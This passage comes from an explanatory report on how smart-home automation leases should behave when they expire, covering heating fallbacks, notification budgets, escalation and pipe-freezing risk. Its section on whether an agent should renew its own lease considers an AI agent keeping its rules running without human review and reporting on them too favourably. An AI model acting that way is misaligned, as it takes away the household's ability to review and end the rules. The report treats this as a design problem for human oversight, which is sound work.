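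The AI Incident Database's *Eight Sleep* entry describes the beds as reportedly stuck at their earlier settings. However, BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025) quotes a customer's post claiming that one side of a bed had "set itself to 110 f" (43 °C) and would not turn down. That temperature is the top of the range given in Slashdot's *Smart Beds Malfunctioned During AWS Outage* (2025). If the post is accurate, the bed changed its setting instead of keeping the earlier one, but nobody appears to have verified the claim.

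Holding a device at its last setpoint can be harmful even if the device regulates that setpoint perfectly. Eight Sleep's Autopilot feature uses calculations on remote servers to change a bed's temperature and position during the night, and any single setting may suit only part of the night. The longer the bed is stuck at one setting, the less likely that setting is to be what the person would have chosen.

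Freezing a device usually gives a person time to look and decide what to do. The outage also removed this advantage, because the person was lying on the device, already knew that something was wrong and had no working control except the power plug.

Eight Sleep responded by restoring manual control. BNN Bloomberg reports that the company began releasing an "outage mode" the day after the failure. Eight Sleep's *Making the Pod outage-proof* calls this Backup Mode and explains that the app connects directly to the bed over Bluetooth. In a cloud outage, the company's staff switch the mode on for affected beds, and users can then turn the Pod on or off, change its temperature and flatten the base. The planned version for Wi-Fi failures starts automatically after five minutes without a connection.

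Backup Mode does not take over Autopilot's automatic adjustments. Eight Sleep's engineers write that they left these out because the Pod can't reliably detect sleep phases without the servers. The bedtime schedule doesn't start either, and a bed that is off when the outage begins stays off until somebody turns it on. In effect, the bed still holds its state during an outage, but the sleeper can now change it.

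The only evidence here for how well Backup Mode works is the company's account, but the principle also applies to leases. A freeze should leave at least one control that works without the assistant, the internet or the expired rule. That control also has to survive a fault in the device. *Eight Sleep is replacing older smart bed hubs* (Dent, 2026) reported that the company was replacing some older equipment that had stopped working altogether, and a Bluetooth connection from the app is unlikely to fix that kind of failure.

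### The case for leaving it alone

If the device is frozen in its current state when a lease expires, nothing starts, stops or moves, so nobody gets hurt by an unexpected change. Freezing also requires no saved snapshot or baseline. Someone told that the rule has ended can still see what the rule was doing, and may realise that the family depends on it.

Leaving the device as it is works best with a moderate setpoint in an occupied home. If a thermostat stays at 19 °C after the automation's lease expires, the household has days to decide what it wants, and the worst likely result is a higher bill. Turning the heating off would cause a problem sooner.

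However, conditions change while the device stays the same. A heater left at 500 W may suit a mild afternoon but is far too weak for a frosty night. Even a thermostat can keep holding a temperature that nobody needs after a guest has left. The last command may also have been one step in a sequence, such as a high setting that would warm a cold room quickly before the rule turned it down.

Freezing the device can also defeat the purpose of the lease, because the expired rule's last command can stay in effect forever. That may cause more trouble than the active rule, which could at least have turned the heater off at 08:00. A freeze is also easy to miss when the room is comfortably warm, because nobody has a reason to check.

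Limiting the values a device may stay at is a partial remedy. For example, a designer could let a heating setpoint stay where it is if it is between 15 and 21 °C, and otherwise move it to the nearer limit. If a rule expired while it was briefly holding the setpoint at 24 °C, the setpoint would move to 21 °C. This range is only an illustration, and a household with a baby or an ill person might need a different one.

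### Freezing for a limited time

Under a limited freeze, the device stays as it is for a while and then moves to a final state. Rockwell's modules hold their state for seconds, long enough to outlast a brief loss of communication. A household lease would need a hold of hours or days to give a person time to respond.

Suppose an automation's lease expires while a spare room's thermostat is set to 21 °C, and the room's weekly schedule is a constant 17 °C. The system could hold 21 °C for 24 hours, notify the household and then return to the schedule. Keeping the room 4 degrees warmer would take 200 W, so the delay would use at most 4.8 kWh extra. Holding 21 °C indefinitely would use that much every day in the heating season.

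The freeze has to last long enough for someone to see the message and act, but end before the frozen state does harm. If a person usually answers within 12 hours and the frozen state is harmless for three days, a one-day freeze works. If an open valve could flood a room in ten minutes and the person usually takes an hour to answer, no freeze will work, and the valve should go to its safe state immediately. The 2 kW heater on a plug should likewise turn off when its rule lapses, unless something else in the room regulates it or the house needs it for frost protection.

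The delay also lets the designer choose when the change happens. If a lease ends at 23:00, the thermostat could keep its last setpoint until 10:00, when the household is more likely to notice the room cooling than overnight. This helps only if somebody is at home or reads the message. If the family is away for a month, a one-day freeze only postpones the final state by a day.

The designer still has to choose a final state that is safe if nobody responds. If turning the heating off in January would freeze the pipes, waiting 24 hours first doesn't make it safe. As with clearing a BACnet slot, the timer should run on the device or a local controller. No study has compared different waiting periods in homes, so any figure, including the 24 hours used here, is a judgement about how quickly people respond and how quickly things go wrong.

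## When should a person be told, and what if nobody answers?

A warning helps only if somebody can read it, decide what to do and act before harm begins. How early to send it depends on the person as well as the device. Renewing a lease may take one tap, but somebody on an aeroplane can't do it until they land.

### A budget of hours

The notice period and the time to harm together set the budget. A warning goes out early enough if

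time to notice + time to decide + time to act < notice period + time to harm.

How long a person takes to respond depends on their circumstances. The designer chooses the notice period, but the time between the lease ending and harm occurring depends on the building, the weather and the device. A designer who doesn't know that time should count it as zero, so that the whole response fits before the lease ends.

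In The Verge's *How my smart home almost saved my vacation*, a reporter describes landing in Atlanta in the summer of 2023 after a nine-hour flight. Her phone showed an alert from her thermostat, which had been signaling for cooling for four hours while her house, 300 miles away, warmed by 8.6 °F (4.8 °C). At 8:30 pm, she decided against paying for an emergency visit. She got home around midnight, called a repair company in the morning and waited another 24 hours for a technician, who fixed a burnt-out capacitor in five minutes.

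Her problem was broken equipment, not an expired lease, but the same delays would occur if a cooling rule lapsed. Suppose the warning goes out just after she turns off her phone for the flight. The times in the table are based on her taking half an hour to decide or, if she needs a technician, calling one at eight the next morning.

| What has to happen | Notice | Decide | Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
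| She renews the lease in the app | 9 h | 0.5 h | about 0 | 9.5 h |
| She has to get home | 9 h | 0.5 h | 3 h | 12.5 h |
| A technician has to come | 9 h | 11.5 h | 24 h | 44.5 h |

If the heat would start to do harm six hours after the cooling stopped, the warnings for the three rows would have to go out more than 3.5, 6.5 and 38.5 hours before the lease expired. A warning sent at expiry would be too late even for the tap in the app. Two days' notice would be enough for all three.

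Unlike a breakdown, a lease's expiry takes no time to detect, because software has the end date months ahead. The thermostat needed four hours of failed cooling to detect a problem.

The reporter spent some of her decision time checking whether the alert was true. She compared the temperature sensors in her speakers and motion detectors, and used a camera to check on her pet rabbit, whose room had a separate cooling unit that still worked. An earlier false reading had taught her to be careful. A sensor had fallen off her garage door, so the app showed the closed door as open. When she used the app to close it, the door opened instead and stayed open all night. She found out the next day, when a neighbour called.

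A lease warning can shorten this stage by giving the end date, the current temperature and the setting the thermostat will return to. Below these details, the person needs one button to renew the rule and another to end it.

### How quickly people answer

People usually look at phone messages within minutes. *Continual Prediction of Notification Attendance with Classical and Deep Network Approaches* (2017) cites a median of 6.15 minutes for notifications from messaging apps. A 2014 study described in *NotiMind* (2017) found weekend medians of 3.5 minutes for messengers and 27.7 minutes for email. According to *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of this research, social pressure makes people respond to personal messages more quickly, so a notice from a heating system is probably more like an email than a message from a friend.

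A designer has to plan for slow responses, though, including the nine-hour flight. A median is therefore the wrong figure for the time budget, because half of all messages wait longer. *Continual Prediction of Notification Attendance with Classical and Deep Network Approaches* also describes a study of over 680,000 users in which better timing cut the mean response time from 54 minutes to 27. Even 27 minutes is well above the messaging medians, perhaps because some messages sit unread for hours.

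People can also open a message without fixing the problem. Water companies have better evidence, because their meters show whether a leak stopped after an alert. *Home water-use app improves water conservation* (Danelski, 2025) describes a study of about 3,600 households in Folsom, California, that had volunteered to use an app called Dropcountr. The app could flag a leak when water use stayed steady for 72 hours. Use fell by roughly 50% on the day after an alert and 30% the day after that, and was still down 9% six days later. These figures probably overstate the alerts' effect, because some flagged episodes, such as a hose left running, would have ended anyway.

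A randomized trial gives firmer evidence. *AMI water meters deliver end-use water and financial savings in leaky households* (Rupiper, Good and colleagues, 2024) reports that smart meters with conservation messages saved 5.24 gallons (about 20 litres) per household per day. According to Water Online (2025), a trade publication, this was 2.7% of the households' water use, and nearly 93% of the saving came from finding and repairing leaks. The comparison group had the same meters and ordinary water reports, but no leak alerts.

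Alerts lead people to repair things, but many people don't respond. The Alliance for Water Efficiency's *Smart Practices to Save Water* (2023) cites a software provider that found 47% of its users opened its leak-repair pages after an alert, compared with 33% without one. Some of the others may have fixed the leak without help, but a designer can't count on that. In the same report's before-and-after comparison at four utilities, timely alerts cut the average volume leaked per meter at single-family homes by 29 to 50%.

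The notification method can also use up the time available. Slides published by Canada's water-industry association (CWWA, 2023) describe programmes that wait for 72 or 120 hours of continuous flow before flagging a leak. They also describe one that mails postcards on the second and fourth Thursdays of the month. Someone whose leak began at the wrong time might not hear about it for more than two weeks.

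### Alarm fatigue and 162 requests a year

People stop responding to alarms that sound too often or are usually wrong. Researchers have studied this closely in home glucose monitors, which warn people with diabetes when their glucose is too high or too low. *Accuracy and Safety of the 15-Day CareSens Air Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* reports that only 5 of one monitor's 42 alerts for glucose below 54 mg/dL matched a reference reading below that level. The monitor also missed 9 of the 17 real lows, even with half an hour's leeway.

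The review *Experiences of Young People and Their Caregivers of Using Technology* cites one study in which alarm fatigue was the most common barrier to adolescents' use of glucose monitors. Parents in two other studies said the alarms disrupted school, and some children turned them off. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit* reports that about 70% of parents and caregivers of children with monitors rated their own sleep as fairly bad or very bad, although worry about the illness must account for some of that.

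Lease renewals are less urgent, but they add up. A household with 40 automations on 90-day leases would receive

40 × 365 / 90 ≈ 162 requests a year,

or about three a week. With a reminder for each, that becomes 324 messages. Three requests a week is a small number next to the dozens of notifications that people already get every day. The greater danger is that the right answer is nearly always "renew", so people may learn to tap it without reading. No study has tested this with leases, but it is what the glucose alarms would lead one to expect.

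Grouping the requests into four seasonal reviews would reduce the interruptions from 162 to four, but the household would still have to decide on all 40 rules each time. If 30 low-risk rules, such as those for lamps, had year-long leases and only the ten that heat, lock or water something came up for review every quarter, the household would make 30 + 40 = 70 decisions a year.

Seasonal reviews also let households choose better end dates. A 90-day heating lease that starts on 1 October ends on 30 December, when the household may well be away. At a review in late September, the household could extend the lease to April.

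The weakness of a grouped review is that people can press "renew all" without checking each rule. Faults are hard to spot even in a single rule, and few people are likely to read a list of 40 carefully. Showing what each rule has done may help more than showing its text. A household that reads "Ran on 61 mornings, and you changed the temperature afterwards on 40 of them" can see that something is wrong. The review could also list protective automations first and exclude them from "renew all".

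The time budget can also determine whether to wake somebody. An alarm at 3 am is justified only if waiting until 8 am would leave too little time to act. A renewal request sent a week before the lease expires can always wait until morning.

### When a driver doesn't respond

Regulators have already had to decide what a machine should do when a person doesn't respond to its request to take over. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. When such a system can no longer drive, it issues a request for the driver to take control, called a transition demand.

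The car keeps driving itself while it waits for the driver to respond. The system has to escalate the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, the system begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which the car turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop in the safest place it can reach. The manoeuvre may start no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand, or at once if the car or the system has a severe failure.

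For events that the system knows about in advance, such as the end of a motorway, the regulation has a stricter requirement that the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. If the car stays at 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres a second, during the 10 seconds of waiting, it covers 361 metres. Braking to a stop at the regulation's normal limit of 4 m/s² takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres, so the demand has to come at least 524 metres before the end of the motorway.

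The end of a lease is also known in advance. By the same reasoning, the notice period for a protective automation should cover both the wait for an answer and the time the fallback needs to take effect. If a minimum temperature has to be set in the thermostat and checked overnight, both steps have to happen before the lease ends.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available before it needs them. The car must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it warns the driver and, within 15 seconds, issues a transition demand. A household system could make a similar check by sending a short test message a month before a lease ends. If nobody acknowledges it, the system could start contacting other people earlier.

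After the manoeuvre, the car does not move off without manual input, and the driver can't switch the system back on until the next engine start. A lapsed household rule should likewise need a person to restart it. Otherwise the agent could recreate the same rule the next morning.

Newer rules keep the same principle. The UN adopted regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, effective January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Some of these vehicles will still rely on a "fallback user" to take over on request. If this person is missing or does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe and controlled state, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's summary.

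For a car without a driver, stopping is nearly always better than continuing. No single action is as reliably safe for a house, where stopping the heating in January may be the most dangerous choice available.

### What silence should mean in a house

Someone who doesn't answer a renewal request may be happy with the rule, may have forgotten about it or may be in hospital. The message may never have arrived. Software can't tell these cases apart when the lease ends, so the household has to decide when it creates the rule what silence will mean.

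What happens to most rules will probably depend on whether silence means "lapse" or "renew". The Alliance for Water Efficiency notes that fewer than 20% of customers typically join a programme when they have to sign up, while only about 1% leave one that enrols them automatically. If people treated leases the same way, a household with 40 rules would keep fewer than eight if silence meant lapse and nearly all of them if it meant renew. People may take more trouble over a rule they use every day, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a lease that renews on silence would remove very few rules.

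There are three reasonable candidates:

| If nobody answers, the rule | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lapses | Lights, or a spare room's temperature | A useful rule disappears because a message went astray |
| Continues for a grace period | Protective automations whose owner may be out of reach | A faulty or unwanted rule keeps running |
| Continues within narrower limits | Rules that mix protection with comfort | The limits may be wrong for the house |

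A grace period adds to the right side of the time budget by giving people longer to answer. Suppose a family is out of reach for three weeks and the warning arrives just after they leave. Seven days' notice and a 21-day grace period give them 28 days, enough to answer after they return. But a bad rule also keeps running during the grace period, so a 90-day lease with 21 days of grace lets it run for 111 days. The grace period also needs a fixed end, because if it were extended each time nobody answered, an unanswered rule would never expire.

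Under narrower limits, a rule that warms the kitchen to 21 °C every morning might be allowed only to keep the house at 12 °C. This would still protect the pipes but leave the household less comfortable. The discomfort is useful because a cold kitchen at breakfast is harder to overlook than a notification. However, somebody has to work out in advance which part of the rule protects the house.

No trial has compared these options in homes. On the reasoning above, convenience rules should lapse. Protective rules should continue within narrower limits if someone can define those limits, or for a grace period if nobody can. An assistant that can't tell which kind of rule it has written could allow a short grace period, as long as each command has its own time limit.

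### Whom to ask next

Escalation gives the household more than one chance to respond before the fallback takes over. A frost-protection lease might use these steps, with times that are only an illustration:

| Before the lease ends | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 days | Message the owner |
| 7 days | Call the owner and message a second contact |
| 2 days | Ask someone on site to look |
| 1 day | The thermostat applies its fallback, and the messages continue |

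The second contact should be a person who can reach the owner another way, such as a partner or an adult child. This helps when the owner misses an alert. According to *Hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes*, for example, glucose alarms at night often wake the partner while the person wearing the monitor sleeps on. A call from a relative also adds social pressure that an automatic message lacks.

Someone on site can see what the sensors miss, as the reporter's neighbour did with the garage door. That person needs a key, a short instruction and a manual control, and has to agree to the role beforehand. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, makes a similar point about cars in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*. It argues that the role of the "fallback user" must be transparent and that regulators should not underestimate its demands.

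The last step has to work without any person, and preferably without the internet. In *Adolescents' and their parents' experiences of using a closed-loop system*, a 14-year-old describes sleeping through an alarm from her automated insulin system until it grew loud enough to wake her. The system also stops the insulin by itself when her glucose is low, so her safety doesn't depend on hearing the alarm.

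When both a person and a machine respond, they can overcorrect. *Hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes* describes people who eat carbohydrates after a low-glucose warning, even though their pump has already suspended their insulin. Their glucose then rises too high. Similarly, a homeowner might turn the heating up remotely while a neighbour plugs in a heater. Each message should therefore list what the device and other people have already done, and the first answer should cancel the remaining steps.

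It isn't always obvious who the "owner" is. The account holder is the easy choice because the software already has their address, but they may be a landlord in another city or a former partner who has moved out. Keeping contact details up to date was among the difficulties utilities most often reported to the Alliance for Water Efficiency. A sensible starting point is to ask the people who live with the result and inform anyone responsible for the building. The following division is a proposal that a tenancy agreement or local law may override.

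| Person | What to tell them | What they may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant or other resident | Any expiry that affects their rooms | Whether to renew or end comfort rules |
| Landlord | Expiries that could damage the building | Whether to renew protection for the building |
| Guest | Changes during their stay | Manual adjustments while they are there |
| Account holder living elsewhere | That a request needs an answer | Who should receive it |

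An account holder who lives elsewhere gets less detail because a heating or lighting rule can reveal when the residents are at home. If a landlord wants to keep frost protection and a tenant wants to end it, the narrower limits could stay in force until they agree. A guest needs a way to turn the heating up but shouldn't be able to cancel protection that the building will need after they leave.

### Should the agent renew its own lease?

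An agent that could renew its own leases would spare the household all 162 requests. No useful rule would lapse because somebody forgot about it or missed a message during a flight.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, issues certificates that let browsers verify the websites they connect to. The certificates expire, and most sites use software to renew them. Let's Encrypt also used to email site operators 20 days and 7 days before the expiry date, according to its *Expiration Emails* page. The page advised operators to renew automatically and to treat an email as a sign that they should check their automation.

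On 4 June 2025, Let's Encrypt stopped emailing subscribers when their certificates were about to expire. *Expiration Notification Service Has Ended* (Aas, 2025) gives four reasons. More and more subscribers had reliable automatic renewal. Let's Encrypt had to keep millions of email addresses to send the notices, which was a privacy concern. The notices cost tens of thousands of dollars a year, and they made the system more complex and so more prone to mistakes. Aas directed anyone who still wanted warnings to outside monitoring services.

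Some of this applies to households, where an escalation system has to store phone numbers for relatives and neighbours, and each extra channel can break. But renewing a certificate mainly involves checking control of a website's address, which software can do, while a household lease is meant to check whether people still want the rule. An agent could renew the heating rule for a guest room every 90 days for years after the guest had left, and each renewal would succeed.

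If an agent renews its own lease, the renewal shows only that the agent is still running. That has some value, because the rules would lapse if the agent crashed or the family cancelled its subscription, but it doesn't make the household review the rules, which was the purpose of the lease. HearthNet's managers have to request each lease from the root agent, but that is another language model.

A household could use two leases to get both benefits. The agent would renew a short lease, perhaps every day, to show that it was still working. A longer lease, which only a person could renew, would set the deadline for a person to review the rule. If the agent stopped renewing the short lease, the device would go to its fallback without waiting for the longer one to expire.

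The agent could still help with the human review by reporting how often each rule ran and how often somebody overrode it. These counts should come from the controller's log, since an agent that wrote a rule may describe it too favourably. The agent could also be allowed to extend the longer lease once, by 14 days, if the family was away and frost was forecast. The local controller would have to count the extensions itself and tell the household about each one. After 104 days without a human answer, the controller should refuse any further extension and apply the fallback, whatever reasons the agent gives.

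## Which way should heating and cooling fail?

In winter, heating should fall back to a minimum temperature that the thermostat maintains by itself. Turning the heating off is safe only while the building stays warm, which may be a few hours or several days. Cooling is less urgent in an empty house but can matter just as much when somebody is at home.

### How fast a house cools

A house loses heat fastest just after the heating stops, when the difference between indoors and outdoors is greatest. A simple formula describes the indoor temperature T after t hours:

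T(t) = T_out + (T_0 − T_out) · e^(−t/τ)

Here T_out is the outdoor temperature, T_0 is the indoor temperature when the heating stops, and e is about 2.718. The building's time constant, τ (tau), is the number of hours it takes for the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures to shrink to 37% of what it was.

τ is the heat the building stores per degree divided by the rate at which it loses heat per degree. The room with the 2 kW heater loses 50 W per degree. If warming its air, walls and furniture by one degree takes 2,500 watt-hours, τ is 2,500 / 50 = 50 hours. Heavy masonry lengthens τ by storing more heat, and insulation and draughtproofing lengthen it by slowing the loss.

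Suppose it is 20 °C indoors and −10 °C outdoors when the heating stops, and τ is 50 hours:

| Time without heating | Indoor temperature |
|---|---|
| 3.5 hours | 18 °C |
| 15.5 hours | 12 °C |
| 35 hours | 5 °C |
| 55 hours | 0 °C |

Warming the room again is slow too. At −10 °C outdoors, the 2 kW heater could eventually bring the room to 30 °C, and the temperature climbs towards that limit along the same kind of curve. If someone discovers the lapse after 15.5 hours and turns the heater on at once, the room will take about 20 hours to warm from 12 °C back to 18 °C.

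The formula assumes steady weather and a building that cools evenly. In a real house, the air cools faster than the walls at first, so it may be colder in the first few hours than the table shows. Sunshine and appliances slow the cooling, and wind speeds it up.

### Simulated houses and five buildings in Alaska

The time constant varies widely between houses. *Surviving the Next Polar Vortex*, by the clean-energy non-profit RMI, describes a simulated power cut in Duluth, Minnesota. RMI counted the hours each of five model homes took to fall below 40 °F (4.4 °C), which it calls "hours of safety". According to slides by Gartman (2022), the simulation used weather from a real week in 2017, when the temperature ranged from 5 to −25 °F (−15 to −32 °C).

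The last three columns below are this report's calculations, not RMI's. They give a rough estimate of τ for each house, based on RMI's results and assuming that the house started at 70 °F (21 °C) and the outdoor temperature stayed at −10 °F (−23 °C), the middle of the range. They also show what the formula gives with that τ in a milder case, with 20 °C indoors and −10 °C outdoors.

| Model home | Hours to fall below 4.4 °C in Duluth | Estimated τ | Hours to 18 °C at −10 °C outdoors | Hours to 5 °C at −10 °C outdoors |
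|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average 1950s home | 8 | 17 h | 1 | 12 |
| Average 1980s home | 23 | 49 h | 3 | 34 |
| Built to the 2009 code | 45 | 96 h | 7 | 66 |
| Net-zero energy ready | 61 | 130 h | 9 | 90 |
| Passive House standard | 152 | 323 h | 22 | 224 |

The 50-hour example is therefore close to the 1980s home. In the 1950s home, a heating rule that lapsed at bedtime could leave the rooms near 5 °C by the next morning.

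Urban Green Council's *Baby It's Cold Inside* (2014) describes similar simulations for New York, using a cold but not extreme week from January 2013. A typical detached house fell to 35 °F (2 °C) after three days and below freezing on the fourth. A typical high-rise apartment was at 45 °F (7 °C) after three days, partly because it has fewer outside walls. Versions with better windows, more insulation and fewer leaks all stayed above 54 °F (12 °C) for the whole week.

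Both sets of simulations assume a blackout. After a lapsed lease the power is still on, so heat from the fridge and other appliances might make a house cool a little more slowly. A renovation can make a larger difference. Vote Earth Now's *Extreme weather is coming for your house* describes a newer study by the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory in which simple retrofits lengthened the time a home stayed safe, with figures from 2 to 42 hours for a winter storm. A time to harm calculated before a renovation may be far too short afterwards, though that error is on the safe side.

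Measurements from real buildings are rarer, because few owners will let researchers turn off the heating in deep cold. For *Thermal Energy System Resilience*, Oberg, Urban and colleagues did this in five military buildings in Alaska in early 2020. They put sensors in many rooms and planned to stop the test if any room fell to 45 °F (7 °C).

The temperature in a well-insulated headquarters built in 2015 did not change significantly over eight hours. (One part of the paper gives the outdoor temperature as −29 °C and another gives it as −40 °C.) A former warehouse kept getting warmer for several hours because the sun was shining in and the heating system was still pumping warm glycol through the building.

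The other buildings cooled unevenly. During a storm with winds up to 100 km/h, an office on the windward corner of one building cooled much faster than a workshop on the sheltered corner. The wind pushed cold air in on one side and drew warm air out on the other. In another building, a room of running servers warmed up while the rest cooled.

A thermostat in a sheltered hallway can show a comfortable temperature while a windward bathroom approaches freezing. A fallback that depends on one sensor needs a setpoint high enough to keep the coldest room from freezing, or a second sensor in that room.

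### When pipes freeze

Water pipes are usually the first expensive thing to fail in a cold, empty house. Gordon studied them for two years at the University of Illinois in *An Investigation into Freezing and Bursting Water Pipes in Residential Construction* (1996). He worked first with a commercial freezer and then in a laboratory built to resemble a household attic, according to Green Building Advisor's *Why Pipes Freeze and How to Prevent It*.

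Gordon found that frozen pipes usually burst from water pressure rather than from ice pushing outwards on their walls. Ice first blocks the pipe, and as more forms, it squeezes the water trapped between the blockage and a closed tap. The pressure rises until something breaks. Dr. Drang (2026), in *Freezing pipes*, reproduces a test on a copper pipe in which the pressure reached about 4,000 psi (roughly 280 bar) before the pipe bulged and burst.

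The pipe breaks at the weakest point of the trapped section, which may be somewhere warm. Dr. Drang, who used to investigate burst pipes for insurers, describes how a joint under a bathroom sink can fail because of ice on the other side of the wall. A temperature sensor under that sink might never have recorded a freezing temperature.

The Illinois tests also produced an outdoor warning threshold of 20 °F (−7 °C). The brochure *Freezing and Bursting Pipes* gives two reasons why the threshold is so far below freezing. An unheated attic is usually a few degrees warmer than the air outside, and water can cool several degrees below its freezing point before ice forms. A survey of 71 plumbers in southern US states supported the threshold. The plumbers saw burst pipes mainly once temperatures fell into the teens Fahrenheit (−7 °C and below).

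The threshold is based on uninsulated pipes in an unheated attic and is meant for places where frost is rare, so it may not hold for other pipes. According to the same brochure, a draught through a crack in an outside wall can freeze a pipe in milder weather.

Pipes in outer walls freeze sooner than the room temperature suggests because they sit between the room and the cold. In steady conditions, and without draughts, the temperature at the pipe is

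T_pipe = T_out + f · (T_room − T_out),

where f is the share of the wall's insulation on the cold side of the pipe. If half the insulation is on each side, the pipe is halfway between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. Combining this with the 50-hour cooling curve, again at −10 °C outdoors, gives these estimates:

| Insulation on the cold side of the pipe | Room temperature when the pipe reaches 0 °C | Time without heating |
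|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0 °C | 55 hours |
| 70% | 4 °C | 37 hours |
| Half | 10 °C | 20 hours |
| One third | 20 °C | Already at 0 °C |

Supercooling would delay the ice, while a draught would make it form sooner. The calculation also shows why Builder's *Winterization 101* advises that a pipe in an outer wall should run on the warm side of the insulation.

The Plastics Pipe Institute's *Resistance of PEX Pipe and Tubing to Breakage When Frozen* (2020) explains that US plumbing codes allow water pipes in outer walls only if the builder protects them from freezing where necessary. The institute, a trade group, also says that PEX, a flexible plastic pipe, can usually expand around ice without splitting. An assistant writing a heating rule is unlikely to know what kind of pipes a house has or where they run, so it should assume that some are vulnerable.

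### What is too cold for people

A temperature that keeps pipes from freezing can still be too cold for people. The World Health Organization's *Housing and Health Guidelines* (WHO, 2018) propose 18 °C as a safe indoor temperature for the general population in cold seasons. Older people, children and people with chronic illnesses may need a higher temperature.

WHO based this partly on studies of blood pressure. Two Scottish studies found that people in homes heated to less than 18 °C had a greater risk of high blood pressure, and in one the odds were almost five times as high below 16 °C. People in cold homes may already be poorer or sicker, so the cold may not explain all of that difference. Two randomized trials in Japan also found higher blood pressure in colder homes.

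The exact figure of 18 °C is less certain than the advice to keep people warm. WHO acknowledges that the evidence can't establish a precise temperature at which harm begins. The UK government's *Minimum home temperature*, an English review, also supports 18 °C but describes the evidence as too weak for a strong recommendation.

For a lease, the uncertainty matters less than how soon the room gets cold. In the 50-hour house, the room falls below 18 °C after 3.5 hours, about a tenth of the time it takes to reach 5 °C. A brief dip below 18 °C is unlikely to hurt a healthy adult, but a frail person may be in danger long before the pipes are at risk of freezing.

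### The lease that ends in December

Suppose the first chilly morning of autumn is 15 September, and someone asks an assistant to set up the heating. With a 90-day lease, the rule will expire on 14 December, just as winter begins. The weather in mid-September would give neither of them a reason to plan for frost.

The problem gets worse over the next few weeks. Every 90-day lease granted between 3 October and 30 November ends in January or February, when much of the northern hemisphere has its coldest weather. Cooling has the same problem, since a lease granted on 1 May ends on 30 July.

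A heating rule's lease would be better if it ended in late spring. A fixed number of days is convenient for software but is unrelated to when the rule becomes safe to remove. If the assistant granted the lease on 15 September, it would run for about 242 days, until around 15 May. The exact end date would vary between homes so that their heating doesn't all change at once.

A household that doesn't trust the assistant with a whole winter can choose a shorter lease, but then the thermostat needs its own safe minimum temperature before December.

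### One minimum for pipes and another for people

The cooling times rule out "off" as the expiry state for heating in a cold winter. It is safer to have the thermostat hold a minimum temperature, turning the heating on only when the temperature falls below it. The heating then stays off in summer, so nobody has to predict which season the lease will end in.

Many thermostats have a frost setting of 5 to 7 °C for this purpose. It protects pipes that run through the heated rooms, but pipes in outer walls may still freeze. If it is −10 °C outdoors and a pipe has half the wall's insulation on each side, the pipe would be at −2.5 °C when the room is at 5 °C, and at −1.5 °C when the room is at 7 °C. *Freezing and Bursting Pipes* warns people who go away in winter against turning the heating down too far.

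A minimum of 12 °C would keep that pipe at 1 °C. In the room that loses 50 W per degree, holding 12 °C instead of 5 °C takes another 350 W, or 8.4 kWh a day. The electricity costs little compared with repairing a flooded house, though it adds up over many rooms and a long winter. At −20 °C outdoors, the same pipe would be at −4 °C even with the room at 12 °C, so colder places need a higher minimum or better-protected pipes.

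Neither setting suits someone at home. An occupied house should fall back to about 18 °C, or warmer for a baby, an older person or someone who is ill. These figures are a judgement based on WHO's guidance and the pipe calculation, and nobody has tested them as expiry settings.

| Situation when the heating lease ends | Suggested minimum |
|---|---|
| Somebody is at home, or the system can't tell | 18 °C |
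| A resident has confirmed that the house will be empty | 12 °C |
| The house is empty and somebody has drained the pipes | Heating can go off if nothing else in the house needs it |

The system should assume that people are at home unless a resident has told it otherwise. Motion sensors can miss someone who is asleep or confined to bed. Keeping an empty room at 18 °C instead of 12 °C takes an extra 7.2 kWh of heat a day, while wrongly treating a room as empty could leave a sick person in a 12 °C bedroom.

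An existing weekly schedule can serve as the fallback if its lowest temperature is high enough. If the schedule drops to 5 °C at night, the thermostat's minimum should override it.

How a smart plug should fail depends on the heater it powers. A heater with no thermostat has no safe position in an empty house, because it overheats the room if left on and lets it freeze if left off, but the plug should fail off. A heater with a built-in thermostat set to 12 °C can regulate the room only if the plug stays on, so the plug should fail on unless the fire risk of leaving a portable heater unattended rules that out.

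### When the thermostat itself stopped

A minimum temperature set in the thermostat works only while the thermostat does. In January 2016, a software fault drained the batteries of some Nest thermostats, which then turned off during cold weather. NDTV's *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*, a reprint of a New York Times article, describes a family who had set theirs to 70 °F (21 °C). Their crying baby woke them at 4 am, and the thermometer in his room read 64 °F (just under 18 °C).

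Matt Rogers, Nest's co-founder, blamed a bug in a December software update. The bug didn't show up for about two weeks, so checking the thermostat on the day of the update would not have revealed it. The company said it had fixed the problem for 99.5% of its customers, but some had to follow a nine-step procedure that included taking the thermostat off the wall, charging it by USB for 15 minutes, and later charging it again for at least an hour.

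It isn't clear how many homes lost their heating. The New York Times article refers to an untold number of customers, but Higginbotham (2016), in *Nest, the Poster Child for the Smart Home, Is Having Relationship Issues*, writes of being one of "a select few people" affected. Even if few thermostats failed, their owners couldn't have fixed them remotely. A customer who was travelling posted that his thermostat was offline and that Nest had no solution.

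A fallback stored in the thermostat can keep a house warm when a rule expires, but not when the thermostat's battery dies. For a house that stands empty in hard frost, an electrician can wire a simple mechanical thermostat in parallel with the smart one. If the temperature falls below its setting, the mechanical thermostat turns the heating on, whatever the smart one is doing. One Nest owner in the New York Times article went further and bought a mechanical thermostat for about $25 after spending over an hour on hold.

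A separate thermostat still needs a working boiler and, usually, electricity. *Freezing and Bursting Pipes* recommends draining the water system as the best safeguard for a long absence, since empty pipes can't burst even if the heating fails.

### Cooling in a heat wave

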